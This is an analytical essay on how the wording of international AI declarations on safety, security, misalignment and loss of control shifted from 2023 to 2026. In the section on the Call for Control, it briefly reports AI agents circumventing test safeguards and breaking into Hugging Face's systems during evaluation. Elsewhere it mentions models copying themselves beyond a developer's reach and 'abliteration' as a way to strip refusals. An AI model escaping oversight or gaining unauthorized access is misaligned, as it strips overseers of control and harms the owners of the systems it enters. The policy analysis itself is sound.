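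The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" seems to begin with the title that the White House gave to AI companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023. The wording was not yet fixed, since the same document also refers to "safe, secure, and transparent" AI. There may be an earlier use, but this one led directly to the international texts.

| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House company commitments | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
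| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima Process | The same |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 | The same, in the title |
| June and November 2024 | G7 in Apulia, G20 in Rio | The same |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | The same, at the end of a list of seven adjectives |
| June 2025 | G7 in Kananaskis | "Secure, responsible, and trustworthy" |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" |
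| November 2026 | Paris Call | "Safe, secure, useful, and widely available" |

In the American original, safety, security and trust were separate headings, each with its own duties. Under safety, companies promised to test their models, including for whether they could help with weapons or copy themselves. Under security, they promised to guard unreleased models against theft and to reward outsiders who found flaws. Trust covered labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what a model can and cannot do, and research on bias and privacy.

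The phrase lost these distinctions when the General Assembly adopted it. None of the nine qualities in the Assembly's definition concerns weapons or self-copying, so a diplomat could quote the American phrase at the UN without mentioning any of the dangers that the American companies had agreed to test for.

The United States did much to spread the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which went from the title of a White House document to the title of a UN resolution in eight months. In October 2023, the phrase appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI and in the G7 leaders' statement welcoming the code of conduct based on the American commitments. By the end of the year, the G7's ministers wanted to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy AI worldwide", according to their *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*. American officials later confirmed that the UN resolution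 mirrors Biden's order, according to Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024).

That origin may later have counted against the phrase. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as Haeck and colleagues note, and five months later the G7 replaced "safe" with "responsible". The timing suggests that the phrase's association with Biden was the reason, but doesn't prove it. The change also altered the meaning, because "safe" describes the system, while "responsible" normally describes the people in charge of it, who can handle a dangerous system responsibly.

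"Secure" is the only one of the original adjectives in every row of the table. At New Delhi, the governments added "robust", which appears in the OECD's 2019 principle that AI should be "robust, secure and safe", but they left out "safe". *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the declaration as made largely of aspirational language from past UN resolutions. If so, the drafters borrowed selectively, because the UN's best-known phrase about AI begins with "safe".

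MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) summarized the draft before the EU and reported that countries would cooperate on making AI "safe and trustworthy", although the draft did not contain that phrase. By then the phrase was so familiar that it was easy to read into a text that lacked it.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) brings back "safe" but not the old phrase. It replaces "trustworthy" with "useful" and "widely available", which are closer to reasons for wanting AI than to conditions it must meet. "Widely available" can conflict with "secure", since a model that anyone can download is hard to keep from criminals. The drafters could have copied the agreed language but wrote something else, so the return of "safe" should not be read as a return to the 2023 position.

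### How to endorse a sentence without promising much

The New Delhi passage on security contains several hedges: "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". "Aspects" does not identify anything as a threat, and "potential" leaves open whether the aspects exist. "Deepening our understanding" refers to study rather than protection, and "remains important" does not assign that study to anyone, so a government could endorse the passage without doing any security research.

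"Potential" can also help get a strong word into a declaration. At Bletchley, governments accepted that AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Without the qualifier, they would have been predicting a catastrophe, and few would have endorsed that. In New Delhi, by contrast, "potential" qualified a word that was already weak.

The word "appropriate" leaves readers to decide which policies qualify. The New Delhi governments recognize the importance of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". Both the EU, which has its AI Act, and a government with no AI law can read this as support for their own approach.

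Lists also let governments avoid deciding what to do when two good things conflict. In Paris, governments called for a global reflection on safety, sustainable development, innovation, linguistic diversity and more, introduced by "inter alia" ("among other things"). Safety is listed first, but the order doesn't give it priority. Suppose a company wants to give away the first model to work well in Quechua, and the model is also very good at breaking into hospital computers. Linguistic diversity favors the release and safety counts against it. The Paris list doesn't settle which matters more, so a government that endorsed it could take either side.

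Governments can refer to earlier texts to keep a commitment without repeating it. In Paris, they noted the companies' earlier commitments without restating any of them. They can also choose which texts to mention. The Élysée text lists the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul companies' commitments and three efforts from 2026 as earlier work, but omits the Bletchley Declaration, the only summit text that contains the word "catastrophic". The New Delhi declaration names no earlier text and mentions only "existing international and other initiatives".

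In the New Delhi declaration, governments only "take note of" a charter on spreading AI. Singh and colleagues report that 92 countries and organizations took note of the charter, while 25 endorsed it. The softer verb can hide this difference in support, and it lets a government sign a declaration while disliking parts of it. DGA Group reports that the EU endorsed the New Delhi text but apparently withheld support for some of its projects because it thought they duplicated UN work.

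### Who asked for the changes?

Drafts can show when wording changed, but they seldom show which government pushed for the change. DGA Group writes that some New Delhi provisions seem to have been softened "under external pressure", but does not say whose. The United States is an obvious candidate. It refused to endorse the Paris statement, which has "Inclusive" in its title, but endorsed the New Delhi text, which omits both "inclusivity" and "safety".

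But India, as host, wanted as many signatories as possible and may have deleted wording before anyone complained about it. The draft would look the same whether the United States or another government demanded the change, or Indian officials guessed what would cause trouble. The copy that reached EU governments was already "revised", and it came without the original or the comments on it.

It usually takes an official's account to find out which government wanted which wording. At Kananaskis, a Canadian official told journalists that Canada had dropped a statement on Ukraine because the Americans wanted to water it down, Ljunggren reported for Reuters. The official gave only one side's version, but named a government and its objection. No comparable account of the AI statement from the same summit has surfaced, so the public record still does not show who preferred "responsible" to "safe".

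## Which changes in national priorities explain the retreat?

No single government's change of policy explains all three texts. The United States turned against the language of safety in January 2025, and this probably mattered most in the G7. France had its own reasons for leaving severe risks out of the Paris statement, and India had different reasons in New Delhi.

The governments' endorsements are a poor guide to their priorities:

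| Government | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France, India and Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

France, India and Canada endorsed all of the declarations, from one that warned of catastrophe to one that didn't contain the word "risk". Their speeches, letters and domestic plans are therefore better evidence of how their priorities changed than their endorsements.

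### The United States

In November 2024 the American government co-hosted the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, according to NIST, the standards agency that housed the American institute. The members' mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) ends with the hope that "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI benefits all of humanity".

Donald Trump took office two months later and rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI within days, according to Government Technology. Trump's order of 23 January, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed this policy.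 The word "safe" appears only once in Trump's order, in the title of Biden's order.

Vice President JD Vance took this message to the Paris summit on 11 February, telling the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He thought strict rules would paralyze a promising technology and protect the companies already in the lead. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he argued, governments should ask who benefits. Although he dismissed safety, he still supported security measures, promising to guard American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

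In June the Commerce Department applied the same distinction to the American AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess rivals' AI systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a decision to put speed and competitiveness ahead of reducing long-term risks.

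That is true of the administration's diplomacy but less so of its domestic policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a month after Kananaskis, the administration acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The plan calls for investment in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs" (quoted in Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*). *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) points to a passage on the "novel national security risks" that the most powerful systems may soon pose.

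So the American government was willing to write about unpredictable models at home, though mainly as a practical problem, because a general can't rely on a system whose behavior nobody can predict. It objected to international bodies taking up such dangers. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who headed the American delegation in New Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, but suspected that the change was mostly "cosmetic".

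Kratsios was also promoting American exports. He announced new programs to help developing countries finance purchases of American chips and models, and volunteers to help install them. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" would shut those countries out of the AI economy.

### Britain's two reasons

Britain and the United States both refused to endorse the Paris statement, apparently for opposite reasons, according to Law Gazette. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Downing Street denied following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to see what the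 government disagreed with in the text.

Five months later, in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, government minister Twycross (2025) gave the same two official reasons in nearly the same words. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it evidently did not object to sustainability itself.

Britain's stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris look weaker after New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration names no security threats and is no clearer about global governance, so by the same standards Britain should have refused it too. Instead, both Britain and the United States endorsed it. Britain may have had other reasons the second time, such as good relations with India, but its decisions matched America's at both summits, and its stated reasons explain only the refusal in Paris. UKAI, a British trade body, had welcomed that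 refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

### What "security" keeps and what it drops

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks he had in mind: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Home Office through a new team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

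Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These claims have some merit. Around the time of Bletchley, British officials used "safety" broadly in diplomacy but narrowly when setting the institute's first priorities, and Kyle later dropped the broad meaning.

The change gave Britain some clarity. The Bletchley Declaration left unclear whether a biased hiring program and an engineered virus were the same kind of problem, whereas Kyle assigned bias to other parts of his department. The new name also suited an institute that works with defense scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. And a minister who wants rapid growth in AI can more easily defend spending on protection from criminals than on protection from AI.

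A model can be misaligned even when nobody has attacked or misused it. The Commerce Department's list of tasks for CAISI leaves out this case, as does the word "secure" in the New Delhi declaration. The list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems. Elsewhere the department promises to look for "vulnerabilities and threats" in American systems as well, which might cover a model that deceives its own developers, but only on a loose reading.

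Kyle (2025) warned about misalignment in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Citing the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves", and that Britain must not ignore them. The warning comes near the end of the letter, and the press release about the renaming has no equivalent. The AI Security Institute describes its current mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which covers misalignment and does not mention security.

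Rachovitsa argues that both institutes now focus only on security risks. This is an overstatement for Britain, whose institute still addresses misalignment, but the evidence supports the claim that both institutes have moved away from social harms. The British institute's public materials replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and no longer referred to "unequal outcomes". In the United States, NIST told scientists working with its institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

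The institutes' international network also changed its name. Rachovitsa reports that the other members initially rejected an American and British proposal to rename it. The head of South Korea's institute responded that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". But in December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the same ten members. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

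The new name avoids both "safety" and "security" and describes a method without naming a danger. This may have been the compromise that kept every member in. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes how the members have since agreed on much about how to test models, including that evaluators should state their purpose, report their uncertainty and try several languages. They have not agreed on whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. Without one, testers might establish that a model can find flaws in software but not whether this would help a criminal more than the people repairing the flaws.

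### France and India as hosts

French organizers hoped the Paris summit would bring investment to Europe's AI industry, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who attended all four summits, recalls in the podcast episode *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026) that European data rules had created an impression that Europeans saw themselves mainly as regulators. The French, he says, wanted to change that image and talk about a future with European companies closer to the frontier.

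DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports that President Emmanuel Macron promised Europe would "simplify" its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The European Commission's president announced €50 billion in public money for AI infrastructure, and companies said they would invest another €150 billion over five years. Macron still defended regulation, but as a condition for growth, telling the same summit that AI needed rules to move forward.

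France's other main interest was AI that serves the public where the market might not. Cuéllar liked the example of ROOST, a philanthropically backed project that builds free safety tools for companies too small to develop their own. Internet companies understand safety in this sense, which fits the "Trust and Safety" of the Paris statement. France and the United States agreed on the main change of direction. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) notes that Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity.

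India's government wanted economic development. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its technology ministry, described AI as probably the last chance for countries of the global South to become rich "before they grow old" (quoted by Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council). If he is right, a delay of a few years would harm India far more than France, because India may not get another chance to become rich once its population has aged.

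In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organizers, said India wanted to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present itself as a provider of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. He said the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", and cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that the risks were real. But he thought the conversations "have moved on from Bletchley Park", because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

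The summit served India's economic aims well. Nolan reports that India's technology minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. On the sidelines, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Cuéllar thinks the rest of the world has to see a reason to take part in the work on safety, so he doesn't think the attention to crop yields, public services and jobs diluted it. But he thinks governments still don't take loss of control seriously enough.

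### Canada and China

Canada helped found the network of safety institutes, and its government published the network's mission statement, which includes the hope for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Seven months later, after Mark Carney had replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister, Canada hosted the G7 summit whose leaders dropped "safe" from that phrase. It is unclear whether Canada wanted the change or accepted it to get a text that everyone would endorse, as it did when it gave up a statement on Ukraine.

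China changed less than the others. Before Bletchley, it had called for development, open technology and a larger role for the UN, and in Paris it was still promoting open-source AI as a way to spread the benefits. It could therefore endorse the Paris and New Delhi texts without changing its position. China also endorsed the one summit text that contains the word "catastrophic", which is evidence against the idea that Chinese participation keeps strong warnings out.

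### Testing the explanations

At least five explanations for the retreat are in circulation. Each predicts something that the record can confirm or contradict.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The host's agenda | The wording changes when the host does, and matches the host's own plans |
| An American veto | Concerns disappear where the United States has to agree, and survive where it stays away |
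| Wider membership | Concerns fade as more governments join, and last where membership is fixed |
| Industry influence | The wording moves toward what companies had asked for |
| The feared harms have not appeared | Governments that know most about the models relax too, and concern returns after a serious incident |

The host's agenda explains the Paris text best. The French draft left out severe risks before the summit began, and the rest of the text matches what Macron wanted. Ray argued after Paris that a host's priorities largely determine what a summit achieves. India's agenda explains the New Delhi text less well. India's plans included a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" and an "AI Safety Commons". Its agenda therefore explains why development came first, but not why the word "safe" disappeared from projects India had named itself.

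The United States did not sign the Paris declaration, and the text still did not mention catastrophic harm, so an American veto cannot explain the omission. According to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025), the United States had reportedly objected to references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", though its government gave no official reasons. The G20 leaders in Johannesburg also left out catastrophic harm while the United States was boycotting their summit.

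A US veto is a more plausible explanation for New Delhi and the G7. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States could endorse the New Delhi text because its commitments are voluntary and non-binding. India wanted as many signatories as possible, so it had good reason to avoid words that the United States had just removed from the name of its own institute. The G7 dropped the word "safe" at its first summit after Trump's return.

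The G7 replaced "safe" with "responsible". NIST had also told its partners to stop using "responsible AI", so an American drafter is unlikely to have chosen that word. If the United States did object to "safe", some other government probably supplied the replacement.

Wider membership seems to be at most a partial explanation for the retreat. The number of countries endorsing the summit texts rose from 28 at Bletchley to about 60 in Paris and about 90 in New Delhi. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School suggested to Transformer that this could matter because an AI superpower has little incentive to discuss national security with countries far from the frontier. But the G7 made the same change with the same seven members. And in Seoul, 27 governments, including Kenya and Rwanda, wrote about misalignment a day after a smaller and richer group of leaders had avoided it.

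The G7 had the same member countries at Kananaskis as at the Apulia summit a year earlier, but five of the seven leaders had taken office in between. Only Macron and Italy's Giorgia Meloni attended both summits. Trump's return was the sharpest change.

Business groups liked the new direction. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift", but he wrote this three weeks after the speech, and his approval is not evidence that business influenced it. Vance accused large companies of wanting safety rules, much as critics of Bletchley had. Anyone who uses company pressure to explain both why the concerns entered the texts and why they left needs to specify which companies wanted what, and when. It is easier to show that governments were courting companies. Britain announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI for growth in the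 same press release as the institute's new name.

The belief in New Delhi that the feared harms had not appeared was probably sincere, but two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of a catastrophe had been one in ten each year, which is higher than any government suggested at Bletchley, there would still have been an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of two years without one.

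The governments with the best access to frontier models did not become less concerned either. Kyle told Parliament that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over eighteen months, and the American plan acknowledged that no one understood the systems well. Transformer reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned shortly before the New Delhi summit that their newest models might be seriously dangerous. The other prediction, that concern would return after a serious incident, remained untested until the summer of 2026.

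## In what form did control and misalignment return in 2026?

Misuse was back in the G7's texts by May 2026, when its technology ministers wrote about hackers and chemical weapons. The topic of human control of AI returned in September, in a declaration led by Norway and Finland. The word "misalignment" followed in November, in a declaration that France organized. The governments behind the last two declarations ask more of companies than the governments at Bletchley did. But there are fewer of them, they do not include the United States or China, and neither declaration contains the word "catastrophic".

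### Evian: a matter for finance ministers

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. In a section headed "Promoting Secure AI", they recognize that malicious people may use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities (G7, 2026). They say less about harm that doesn't require an attacker, giving only "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities" as examples. The term "design flaws" arguably covers misalignment, but it also covers ordinary product defects. The ministers kept the phrase "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" from Kananaskis, and used "safe" and "safety" only about children online.

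*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that on 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and that the company shut them down worldwide without notice. The Danish newspaper B.T. names the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June, and reports that Washington wanted to keep foreigners from using them (*G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026). The order gave America's allies another concern before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, on 15 June.

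The G7 leaders put their paragraph on AI in a statement about economic growth, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In response to the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss "emerging opportunities and potential risks", including those for banks, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information. That group's members come from financial supervisors, finance ministries and central banks, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026), so both requests went mainly to officials responsible for the financial system.

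The G7 leaders did not mention frontier AI at Kananaskis in 2025. At Evian a year later, they mentioned frontier AI again, but not the dangers that earlier declarations had associated with it.

The G7 leaders discussed more than they put in writing. According to Bitter, the founders and chief executives of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined them for a working session for the first time. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, summarizes the companies' message as a call for global rules and adds that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. Bitter also describes an agreement on "impartial evaluations" and common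 standards for assessing models, which put testing back on the agenda.

A session with guest countries was titled "Ensuring a Safe, Rapid and Efficient Rollout of Artificial Intelligence", according to IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026). In that title, "safe" describes the rollout, and a government could read it as a promise about speed.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September, a group of leaders issued a short declaration in their own names, with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, at the top of the list. The official copy, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists as first endorsers leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission.

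The leaders' stated reason is that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They were describing things some systems had already done, whereas the governments at Bletchley and Seoul had written about what such systems might do. They don't name an incident, but the description fits the one that the UN's scientific panel analyzed that month, in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems.

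The leaders then state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Because they have just described systems that got around the limits people set for them, it is hard to read this as asking only that a person review decisions such as a refused loan. Without that context, the sentence would add little to what UNESCO's members wrote in 2021 or what China proposed in 2023. The text does not use the terms "misalignment" or "loss of control".

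The Call makes three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
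- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

Under the first request, the companies themselves would write the protocols that make testing mandatory. This is less strict than the usual sense of "mandatory", in which someone else imposes the duty. The leaders did not ask for laws, though they may have wanted them.

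The third revives the work on thresholds that ministers began in Seoul and let lapse in Paris. The Call adds that states should meet when a model crosses a threshold. It leaves open who would set the thresholds and what the states would do once they had met.

Ten of the 20 countries, including Norway, Finland, South Africa and Kazakhstan, had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names, so the concern had reached some new governments. Several earlier supporters, including Britain, France and Japan, were not on the first list, though these three endorsed a similar text seven weeks later. The Call remained open to others. China's absence is harder to explain from the wording, because in 2023 it had supported discussing an AI institution within the United Nations and had asked for AI to remain under human control. It may not have wanted to join somebody else's initiative or to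 accept verification, but it gave no reason in the Call's record.

The UN Security Council met on AI two days later, on 23 September. The governments that gathered in Paris in November cited that meeting among the efforts that had helped prepare for their own, but they cited no resolution or statement from it.

### What the G7's ministers changed between May and October

Canada wanted something more permanent, an international organization for AI safety. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had talked to G7 counterparts that day about setting one up (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

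The G7's digital ministers met again on 20 October, this time online. France issued a chair's statement, which 日本時事新聞 describes using the Japanese government's provisional translation. Comparing it with the declaration of 29 May is unusually informative because both came from the same group, under French chairmanship and during the same American administration.

The ministers again divided the risks into two groups. The group covering malicious use hardly changed, and still included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. In the other group, unintended behavior that could lead to loss of control replaced "design flaws". The ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, and saw a need for coordinated sharing of information about risks and incidents.

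The comparison has a serious weakness because ministers adopt a declaration together, whereas a chair's statement is the chair's account of a discussion. The United States took part in the meeting but did not necessarily accept every phrase. The statement's wording may reflect some disagreement. According to the translation, the French presidency recognized the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global". A chair with everyone's support would more naturally have written that the members recognized this. The passage on loss of control has no such attribution, which suggests but does not prove that nobody insisted on being distanced from it.

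France's sentence reappeared three weeks later in the Paris Call. In it, nine governments, not including the United States, state as their own view that frontier models cross borders in their "development, deployment and impact" and that their risks are "therefore inherently global".

The October statement is about the "security" of frontier models. In 2025 that word had covered misuse but little of misalignment. In 2026 ministers also discussed unintended behavior and loss of control under it, so a reader who searched these texts for "safety" would miss the change.

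The ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to connect four existing G7 channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. The statement presents the group as one option among several. It would be much more modest than Solomon's organization or the UN institution in the Call for Control, though it might be quicker to set up.

In April 2025, 19 organizations answered the first questionnaire on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and by October 2026, 31 had answered the revised one.

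### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together the leaders of eight other countries, the American treasury secretary, officials from the UN and the OECD, and researchers including Yoshua Bengio. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) also lists the heads of seven AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The communiqué presents the meeting as a continuation of the leaders' session with AI companies at Evian. About fifty people took part in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

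The companies endorsed the same text as the governments in the Paris Call, whereas in Seoul and New Delhi the companies had made their promises in separate documents. "We" in the Paris Call often includes both the people who build frontier models and the people who might regulate them, so a reader has to check each sentence to see who is promising what.

The first commitment in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available in full from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework is to focus on "dangerous misuse", including in cyberspace and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

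The ministers in Seoul had already used "misalignment" in May 2024, also next to "misuse". No other declaration discussed so far contains the word. The Paris Call cites the promises that companies made in Seoul but not the ministers' statement, so the word may have come from that statement or from the ordinary vocabulary of the researchers in the room. The Paris Call seems to be the first summit-level text in which governments jointly used the phrase "loss of control". At Bletchley they had written of "issues of control", and in Seoul of models that evade oversight.

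They also allowed for loss of control without misalignment, since "growing autonomy" covers cases where people hand over too much work to a system that follows instructions. The text does not define any of these terms.

In a further difference from Bletchley, the phrase has consequences elsewhere in the text. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the operations they control, even while a model is in training or used only inside the company. Governments and companies recognize the value of sharing timely information about "AI control incidents", and governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's built-in refusals that anyone can try on a model with public weights.

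The OECD's 2024 clause on overriding AI systems had not assigned the job to anyone. In the Paris Call, developers accept it.

The French title complicates any conclusion about the word "safety". The Élysée published the text in English as the "Paris Call for AI safety and security" and in French as the "Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle", where "sécurité" covers both "safety" and "security". A French official could therefore have moved from "security" in October to "safety and security" in November without noticing a change.

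### The copies do not match

Governments published slightly different versions of the Paris Call.

| | Canadian copy | Dutch copy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 November | 10 November |
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
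| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |
| Results wanted "in transparency, incident reporting..." | "...and risk management" | "...risk management and verification" |

The extra countries were probably added because officials are still updating the list, as a note in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says, and the leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had all attended the meeting. Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose head was also there, may have been dropped through a clerical error.

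The missing word "verification" is more interesting. It means checking that companies or governments do what they have promised, and the leaders behind the Call for Control had wanted an international institution that could enable it. The host's version includes the word, since it appears in the Élysée's English copy.

Canada probably posted a slightly earlier draft. Its page is time-stamped 1:40 p.m., about an hour before the Élysée's if that is Ottawa time. Canada is unlikely to have deleted the word "verification", because Prime Minister Mark Carney had endorsed the Call for Control in September. If this is right, somebody added the word very late, and no objection was strong enough to stop it.

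Perhaps they had little reason to object. The word occurs once in the Dutch copy, in a list of matters on which the participants agree that results are urgently needed. None of the three commitments that follow addresses it. The closest is evaluation by independent outsiders, from which people can learn about a model but not whether a company kept its promises.

### Compared with Bletchley

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
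|---|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed it | 28 countries and the EU | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nine countries, with companies |
| United States and China | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Strongest words for the harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Serious risks to safety and security" | "Serious harm" and "large-scale damages" |
| Control | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "Human direction, oversight and control" | "Model misalignment, including loss of control" |
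| Testing | Left largely to companies, with governments encouraging openness | "Mandatory" before deployment | A common framework and published results |
| Incidents | Not mentioned | Shared reporting of serious ones | Shared information and early warning |
| New institution | A research network | Possibly one created through the UN | Perhaps a "cooperation mechanism" |

In 2026 governments were more specific about how AI could go wrong and what to do about it, but vaguer about how bad the result might be. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 had done something similar when they replaced "catastrophic" with "severe".

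There are innocent reasons for the milder adjectives. Governments had no incident to cite at Bletchley, so they justified the summit by the size of a possible disaster, but by September 2026 they could cite a break-in. The nine governments in Paris also wanted companies to endorse the text, and a company may hesitate to sign a statement that calls its own product potentially catastrophic. However, the milder wording gives weaker support for expensive precautions, because "serious harm" could also describe the theft of a customer database. A future negotiator arguing for such precautions would rather quote Bletchley.

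By these lists, 24 countries endorsed at least one of the two texts, close to Bletchley's 28, but most frontier models come from the two countries that endorsed neither.

### "It lacks teeth"

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The Call's text largely supports this criticism.

The promise about shutdown is the most concrete one, but it applies only to operations "within their control". If a model has copied itself to computers its developer cannot reach, the promise no longer covers it, even though that is when people would need it most. The phrase was probably meant only to say that a company can't be responsible for a model it has already given away. The text also lists "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples of what counts, so a company might comply with a mechanism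 that only slows a model down.

Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders no access to its models could therefore refuse evaluation on the grounds that this is its existing practice.

The participants also promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized. This could be demanding in a country that has such standards, but it requires nothing in a country without them. Governments only "recognize the need" for clear laws on compensation for large-scale damage, partly to give companies legal certainty.

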